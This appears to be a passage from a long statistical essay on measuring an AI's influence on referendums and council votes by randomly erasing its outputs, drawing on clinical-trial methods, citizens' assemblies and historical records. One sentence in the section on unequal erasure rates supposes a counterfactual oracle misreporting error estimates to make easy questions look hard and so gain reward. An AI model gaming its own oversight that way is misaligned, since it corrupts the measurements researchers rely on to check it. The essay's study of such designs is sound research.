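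A forecaster can also be right most of the time and still have a low R². In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, computer models distinguished melanomas from other skin marks reasonably well. But they reduced the number of confirmed diagnoses needed only from 1,334 to about 1,300, because just 1.8% of the images showed melanoma. The same can happen with pass/fail votes. A forecaster who correctly calls 90% of passing motions and 90% of failing ones has an R² of 0.64 if half of all motions pass, but only 0.39 if nine in ten do.

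### When there are only three or four erasures

A popular refinement called PPI++ estimates the weight λ from the same real outcomes that correct the forecasts, so that it can discount a poor forecaster. With very few outcomes, that estimate is itself unreliable. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, prove that for n outcomes that follow a bell curve, PPI++ beats the plain mean only if the correlation between forecasts and outcomes exceeds

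1/√(n − 2)

With three erasures, the correlation would have to exceed 1, so no forecast can help. With four, it must exceed 0.71, and even an excellent forecast loses most of its value. By their formula, a forecast with an R² of 0.9 reduces the variance by only 27% with four erasures and by 69% with ten.

PPI++ can also make results look more certain than they are. Mani and colleagues tested it on protein data in which predictions and measurements had a correlation of 0.81. With 20 measurements, its confidence intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time.

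Eyre and Madras (2024) also found in *Regression for the Mean* that PPI++ could do worse than ignoring the predictions when measurements were scarce. Their remedy shrinks the estimated weight towards zero, which makes it less sensitive to chance. With three or four erasures, it seems safer to fix the weight in advance, either at 1 or at a value estimated from old votes. The estimate then remains unbiased and still benefits from a good forecast.

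The typical surprise is still hard to estimate from so few votes. With four erasures, a 95% confidence interval for the AI-free mean must extend 3.18 standard errors in each direction instead of 1.96, unless old forecasts provide a better estimate of the spread. Chen and colleagues found that their approximation was least accurate with fewer than about 25 measurements.

The researcher can apply the permutation test to the surprises to check whether the AI has any effect. *Inference with few treated units* (2025) notes that the test remains exact even with a single treated unit. But rejecting the hypothesis of no effect doesn't show how large the effect is.

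### Unequal erasure rates

Some towns are harder to forecast than others, and erasing outputs there more often gives more information. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, set each case's chance of measurement in proportion to the expected size of its forecast error. They then divide each observed error by that chance, so that cases with high rates don't count too much. If town i has erasure rate πᵢ, the estimated AI-free mean is

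(1/N) · Σ [fᵢ + ξᵢ(Yᵢ − fᵢ)/πᵢ]

where ξᵢ is 1 if the draw erases the town's output and 0 otherwise. Dividing raw vote shares by the erasure rate can produce absurd estimates, but surprises are close to zero, so the problem is much smaller here.

Suppose the forecasts typically miss by 4 points in ten contested towns and by 1 point in the other 30. An erasure rate of 17.5% in every town gives seven erasures on average and a standard error of 0.75 points for the 40 towns' AI-free mean. Rates of 40% in the contested towns and 10% elsewhere also give seven erasures on average, but lower the standard error to 0.56 points. Equal rates would need about 11 erasures on average to match that. Detecting a 3-point effect takes about five erasures on average with equal rates, and about three when the rate is higher in the contested towns.

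The erasure rate can also account for cost. The best rate is proportional to the expected error divided by the square root of the cost, so a vote that costs four times as much to erase as another with the same expected error should have half the rate. Unlike an exemption, this keeps expensive votes in the study.

The method depends on knowing where the forecasts are weak. If all 40 towns are equally hard to forecast, the rates of 40% and 10% raise the standard error from 0.75 to 0.92 points. Very low rates are especially risky. If a town with a 2% erasure rate has a forecast error of 8 points, erasing its output would shift the estimate for all 40 towns by 10 points. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) also attributes some of the method's poor results to extreme probabilities, and proposes a more robust way to set them. A simple precaution is to set a minimum rate for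 every town.

*Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) uses pilot data to choose the rates and the forecast's weight. With only 40 towns, the pilot data would have to come from old votes. An AI should not supply the error estimates that determine its own erasure rates, because a counterfactual oracle earns a reward only under erasure and would gain from making easy questions look hard.

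### Stopping when the answer is clear

Since the towns vote over several years, the researcher can check the results along the way and stop erasing outputs once the effect is clear. But each check adds to the risk of a false positive. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated that five equally spaced tests at the 5% level have a 14% chance of producing at least one false positive. Testing at the 1.58% level each time brings the overall risk back to 5%.

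If forecasts have an R² of 0.75, so that the typical surprise is 2.5 points, and the draw erases half of the outputs, a single test needs 29 votes for a 90% chance of detecting a 3-point effect. According to Pocock's figures, a design with five looks may need up to 35 votes, but it stops after 20 on average if the effect is 3 points. This reduces the average number of erasures from about 15 to 10. Two looks provide most of the saving, with an average of 23 votes. But if the AI has no effect, the study will usually run to the end and use more erasures than a single test would.

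Bodden, Hilgers and König (2025), in *Randomization in clinical trials with small sample sizes using group sequential designs*, simulated trials with at most 24 patients and three looks at the data. A single test at the end would have about 69% power to detect an effect of one standard deviation. Pocock's approach, which uses the same threshold at every look, reduced power to 61%. O'Brien–Fleming thresholds, which are strict at first and looser later, reduced it only to 68%. These figures assume a known standard deviation, and power was lower when the researchers had to estimate it.

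For small trials that may become unbalanced, Bodden and colleagues prefer the Lan–DeMets method, which recalculates the thresholds at each look from the information collected so far. Erasure studies are especially likely to be unbalanced early on. At an erasure rate of 10%, the first eight votes have a 43% chance of including no erasures, which would make a comparison impossible.

*Confidence sequences* are series of intervals that stay valid however often the researcher checks them, even after every vote. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) constructs them for a wide range of data, and *Anytime-valid t-tests and confidence sequences for Gaussian means with unknown variance* (Wang and Ramdas, 2023) covers bell-curve data whose spread the researcher doesn't know. This flexibility makes the intervals wider. In a simulation in *Design-Based Confidence Sequences*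 (2022), one exact method detected a harmful effect only after 210 time periods. With 40 votes, two or three planned checks are more practical.

Stopping early also tends to exaggerate the effect. In the five-look example, the first look comes after seven votes, when only an estimate of at least 4.6 points is significant. Any study that stops there will overstate a true effect of 3 points.

The interim results should also stay secret. Townspeople who hear that the AI seems to favour one side may start to distrust it, and the remaining votes would then measure a different effect. Pocock warned of a similar problem in clinical trials, where doctors who see a promising but inconclusive difference may leave the trial or interfere with the random assignment. He suggested giving the detailed results only to a small committee, such as a statistician and a doctor from outside the trial, until the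 difference is large enough to justify stopping.

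## Can more plentiful observations stand in for rare decisions?

Good forecasts and careful designs make each erasure more informative, but they don't add observations in a country with only four erased referendums. A researcher could use observations that are easier to collect: citizens' panels that meet without AI, votes in villages and towns, records from before AI existed, or a model's predictions of how people would vote. Each can give a biased estimate because none is a binding national decision that today's voters make without the AI's output.

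More data reduces chance error but leaves bias unchanged. The two combine as

mean squared error = bias² + variance

where the mean squared error is the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth. With σ at 5 points, the mean of four erased referendums has no bias and a standard error of 2.5 points. A substitute with so much data that its variance is practically zero is therefore better only if its bias is below 2.5 points. With 20 erasures the limit falls to 1.1 points. For referendums on mixed subjects, where σ is about 12, it is 6 points with four erasures, so a rather crude substitute could still be an improvement.

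### Parallel assemblies

Suppose a country votes on a housing law with the AI's help while several randomly drawn panels of citizens consider the same question without it. The panels give an AI-free answer to that question, which erasure can't do for any vote that people take with the AI. Organisers can also convene as many panels as they can afford.

One panel isn't enough, for reasons that come up when Redman, a designer of citizens' assemblies, debates two of their critics, Spada and Peixoto, in *How representative is it really?* Redman defends panels of 30 to 100 people partly because many of them recommend a proposal only if 80% of members support it. This threshold does protect against flukes. If half the population supports a proposal, a random panel of 40 has about a one in 11,000 chance of starting with 80% in favour. But a proposal with 60% support would reach the threshold in fewer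 than 1% of such panels. A researcher who wants to know what the public would choose should therefore record the vote shares and ignore the threshold.

Spada and Peixoto object that a voting rule can't make a small panel representative, because members change their minds during deliberation in ways that depend on who else is in the room. They propose repeating the same assembly many times with different samples and averaging the results, or starting with a much larger sample. If the standard deviation between panels on the same question is at least 8 points, reducing the standard error to 2.5 points takes at least ten panels.

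Repetition doesn't remove the biases that all the panels share. Members know that the real decision is happening elsewhere, so they may take less care or feel freer to make a symbolic choice. A parallel panel has no impact by design, which also affects who comes. On average, about 5% of people accept an invitation, and all three correspondents agree that people are more willing to take part when they expect to have an impact. Payment can help with attendance, and Redman mentions a proposed Australian assembly that would pay members A$3,000 for eight weekend meetings. But few voters spend eight weekends on a referendum, so the panels may show what people would choose after long study rather than what the electorate would have chosen. Members also come from a society that uses AI, so AI has already influenced them.

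Some of these biases cancel if the researcher gives the AI's output to a random half of the panels and compares the two halves, because low stakes and unusual members then affect both. With 100 panels in each half, the minimum detectable effect is about 3.2 points. That would take 8,000 members, around 160,000 invitations and, at the Australian rate, A$24 million in payments. The comparison would still measure the AI's effect on small groups that discuss its output at length, which could be quite different from its effect on millions of people who see a headline about it.

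### Votes in villages and towns

Local decisions have real stakes and are far more common. In *On the mechanics of the political resource curse*, Armand, Costa and colleagues (2018) studied 206 communities in northern Mozambique after the discovery of a huge offshore gas field. They randomly assigned each community to one of three programmes or to none. In the first programme, only local leaders received information about how the country would manage the gas. In the second, citizens received it too. The third added meetings, modelled on the São Tomé forum, in which citizens discussed what their community should do with the future revenue.

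If 206 communities each held a vote, with the AI's output erased in half of them and a σ of 12 points, the minimum detectable effect would be 4.7 points, compared with 11 for 40 national referendums. But it is hard to know when a result about a school roof or a village road applies to a national election.

In Mozambique, the effect of the same information depended on who received it. When only the leaders received it, they became more tolerant of corruption and misused more of the money meant for the community. When citizens received it as well, trust and demands for accountability rose. A study of councils in which only the mayor reads the AI's advice would therefore be a poor guide to an election in which everyone can read it.

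Drug regulators face a similar problem when a company wants to use adult results to support a medicine for children. In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on such borrowing, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (FDA, 2026). It describes two diabetes drugs for which reviewers accepted adult data. The disease progresses differently in children, but its underlying biology is similar. For votes, the equivalent would be evidence that the AI influences people in the same way in both settings, for example by supplying facts they lack. Some routes of influence hardly exist in a village, such as an AI's forecast leading a party to rewrite its manifesto.

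The FDA also considers borrowing from randomised comparisons safer than borrowing results for one treatment alone. Here, that means transferring the AI's effect rather than the vote share without the AI. We can't estimate support for a national tax from the share of villagers who want a new road, but an AI might move both votes by a similar number of percentage points.

If the effect differs between kinds of voters, a researcher can adjust for the mix of voters. Suppose the AI moves people with no firm opinion by 6 points and committed partisans by 1 point. If 80% of voters in local polls have no firm opinion, the average local effect is 5 points. If 20% of voters in a national election have no firm opinion, the predicted national effect is 2 points. This works only if researchers recorded the characteristic that changes the effect, and if each kind of voter responds in the same way at both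 levels.

Without any adjustment or discount, the local votes would dominate the combined estimate. Combining the 206 local votes with 40 national referendums, four of them erased and with a σ of 5 points, would give the local estimate about 71% of the weight. If the AI moved local votes by 5 points but did not move national votes, the combined estimate would average about 3.6 points. The FDA warns of the same problem with adult data, which would often overwhelm the results from children regardless of what those results were.

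### Records from before AI

Every vote before chatbots existed was AI-free, and some countries have more than a century of records. When a disease is too rare for medical researchers to recruit enough patients, they similarly supplement a trial's control group with *historical controls*, patients in earlier trials who received the standard treatment. The risk is drift over time, and *Evaluation of the Fill-it-up-design to use historical control data* lists changes in standard care and in the kinds of patients among the causes. Electorates drift too, as parties, media and generations change.

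The simplest discount is the *power prior*. A prior describes what researchers believe before a study, and this one raises the likelihood of the old data to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 0 ignores the old data and a power of 1 counts it as fully as new data, according to *Information borrowing in phase II randomized dose-ranging clinical trials in oncology*. *Applicability and added value of novel methods to improve drug development* notes that in most cases the power is the fraction of the old sample that counts.

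The arithmetic is simple for pass/fail votes. Suppose the council with ten erased motions, of which seven passed, had passed 150 of 200 motions in the years before AI. At a power of 0.1, the old record counts as 15 passes and 5 failures. Adding the erased votes gives 22 passes in 30 motions, so the estimated AI-free pass rate is 73%, with a standard error of about 8 points instead of the 14 from the erased votes alone. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, calls such numbers "pseudo-counts". Their total, here 20, is the prior's *effective sample size*, the number of new observations that would carry the same information.

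But why 0.1 and not 0.5? A *hierarchical model* derives the discount from the amount of drift. It treats the average of each era as a random draw around a long-run average, with standard deviation τ (tau). The old era and the present one each differ from the long-run average with variance τ², so the gap between them has variance 2τ². The formula in *How to use prior knowledge and still give new data a chance?* adds the chance error of the old average itself. For 40 old referendums with σ = 5, that error has a variance of 25/40, or 0.625. Since one erased referendum has a variance of 25,

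effective sample size = 25/(2τ² + 0.625)

| Drift between eras (τ) | Erasures that 40 old referendums are worth | Standard error when combined with four erasures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 0.8 points |
| 1 point | 9.5 | 1.4 |
| 2 points | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| 3 points | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 5 points | 0.5 | 2.4 |

With a drift of 2 points, 40 old referendums provide about as much information as three new ones, which corresponds to a power of 0.07. Even unlimited records from that era would provide only as much information as 3.1 new referendums.

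Medical data lose just as much of their weight when they are reused in a new study. *Bayesian dynamic borrowing in group-sequential design for medical device studies* combined four earlier studies, with 983 patients in total, whose results disagreed far more than chance would explain. The resulting prior has two parts, with pseudo-counts of 65 and 22, so the 983 patients were worth roughly 47. In a simulation in *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials using External Controls* (2025), four past trials with 30 controls each were worth about 19 new patients. Tripling the size of those trials raised this only to about 41.

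Skipping the discount can make false positives very common. Suppose votes have drifted by 3 points since the old era and the AI has no effect. A researcher who pools 40 old referendums with the four erased ones, and compares them with 36 assisted ones, has a 68% chance of reporting an effect. Using the discount for τ = 2 lowers this to about 5%, the usual risk, though it would be 18% if the drift were 6 points. When there is no drift, the same discount raises the power to detect a 6-point effect from 62% to 87%. No method can provide that gain and also guarantee no extra false positives, a limit that *Bayesian Methods Incorporating Baseline Covariates for Borrowing Historical Control Data* describes as well known.

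Some methods automatically borrow less from old data when new data disagree with them, but they need enough new data to detect the disagreement. Suppose the old referendums averaged 50%, and a researcher gives even odds that this average still holds or that it is only a rough guide, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the four erased votes average 47%, the probability that the old average still holds rises from 50% to 68%, because chance alone often produces a 3-point gap with so few votes. The method would abandon the old average after a 10-point gap, but a researcher could easily notice a gap that large without it.

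A disagreement is also hard to interpret. Votes may have shifted because society changed, or because years of AI use changed what people think even when the AI's output is missing. Old records can't show which explanation is right.

### What regulators accept

In its nonbinding draft, the FDA allows companies to borrow from old studies if they give "strong justification". It says they should choose the studies by rules set in advance, consider how recent and relevant the data are, simulate what happens if old and new results conflict, and report the effective sample size. In some cases, the FDA sees an advantage in settling the method before anyone involved knows the old studies' results. Election results are already public, so a researcher can't do this, but should at least fix the period and the discount before the first erasure, because it would otherwise be easy to pick a decade that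 makes the AI look harmless.

Data from an earlier trial, formally included in the main analysis, helped Rebyota, a treatment that prevents repeated gut infections, gain approval in 2022. Replacing the randomised control group altogether is riskier. In early 2026 the FDA turned down a therapy for Hunter syndrome, a rare genetic disease, partly because its comparison group came from records of untreated patients, according to Citeline's *Mixed messages from FDA*. Yet a draft FDA framework from that February would let companies rely on such records when a disease is too rare for a randomised trial (AMCP's *The FDA Releases Draft Framework to Accelerate Individualized Therapies for UltraRare Diseases*). In October the agency announced a plan to "reimagine" its regulation of rare-disease drugs (Jensen, 2026, *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs*).

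European rules are less settled. The European Medicines Agency acknowledges in *Concept Paper for the Development of a Reflection Paper* (EMA, 2026) that its position on these methods in confirmatory trials is unclear, and it plans to publish a final paper in June 2028. It expects to adopt a separate paper on external controls by mid-2027, but that paper won't cover records that only supplement a randomised control group (*Concept Paper on the Development of a Reflection Paper*, EMA, 2026). Old referendums would be used in this way, to supplement the erased ones.

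### Erasure inside a model

The least demanding substitute requires no AI-free decisions. In the oracle design in Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, the AI builds a model of the world and makes one change, so that the people in the model always see a blank screen. It works out which answer would best predict events in that imagined world, then shows the answer to real people. The AI therefore helps with every real decision, while its answer describes what would happen without that help.

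The weakness, as Holtman notes, is that the blank screen never occurs in the real record from which the AI learns, so its model must extrapolate. Suppose an assembly always receives a briefing from the AI, between one and ten pages long, and support for its recommendation rises steadily from 52.5% with one page to 57% with ten. A straight line through these results predicts 52% with no briefing. But perhaps the first page matters most because members learn from it what the AI recommends, and support without it would be 48.5%. Both accounts fit the recorded votes equally well, but only the first predicts that the motion would pass without a briefing. More votes with briefings can't show which is right. If the second account is true and σ is 5 points, it would take 16 real erasures to have an 80% chance of rejecting the straight line.

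Holtman suggests that a better learning system could use occasions when people received an answer to a different question that revealed nothing about the current one. For example, if the AI briefed an assembly only on parking, it had almost no influence on the assembly's vote on the library that day. Such votes may be common, but they aren't a random sample. Members probably consult the AI on the motions they find difficult, so we may learn little from the library vote about how they would handle a difficult motion alone. Random erasures don't have this problem. Holtman interprets those in the original counterfactual oracle design as a form of exploration, in which a system tries an action to learn what follows.

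### Measuring the bias

The usefulness of all four substitutes depends on their bias, which researchers can detect only by comparison with real AI-free decisions, and measuring it directly takes many such decisions. Suppose a substitute has a bias of 2.5 points, which makes it exactly as good as four erased referendums. Comparing it with those four gives only a 17% chance of finding a significant difference. An 80% chance requires about 32 erasures, but the erased votes alone would then have a standard error of 0.9 points, making the substitute unnecessary. For any σ, detecting the bias at which a substitute is no better than a group of erased decisions takes about eight times as many erasures as that group contains.

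A researcher who can guess the size of the bias does better by combining both sources. If the substitute's variance is negligible, the best weight for it is

v/(v + bias²)

where v is the variance of the erased mean. With four erasures and a bias of 2.5 points in an unknown direction, the weight is one half and the typical error falls from 2.5 to 1.8 points. Even a substitute with a bias of 5 points deserves a weight of 20%, and reduces the error to 2.2. Overconfidence is costly, though. If the researcher assumes a bias of 1 point and it is really 5, the typical error is 4.3 points, much worse than using the four erasures alone.

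Substitutes that predict each decision separately have a further advantage, because erased votes can correct their predictions. This correction removes any bias that is the same in every decision, whatever its size. Suppose a model like Holtman's overstates support by 6 points on average, and its errors vary around that average with a standard deviation of 3 points. On its own, the model gives a worse estimate than four erased referendums. After correction with those four, the model gives the AI-free mean of all 40 referendums with a standard error of 1.4 points, compared with 2.4 without the model.

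A single average from old records can't be used this way, since it makes the same prediction for every vote. Panels can, but one per referendum is too noisy. The standard deviation of panel results is 8 points, which is larger than the variation between referendums, so subtracting those results in full would raise the standard error to at least 3.8 points. Matching the model would take at least eight panels per referendum, or 320 in all.
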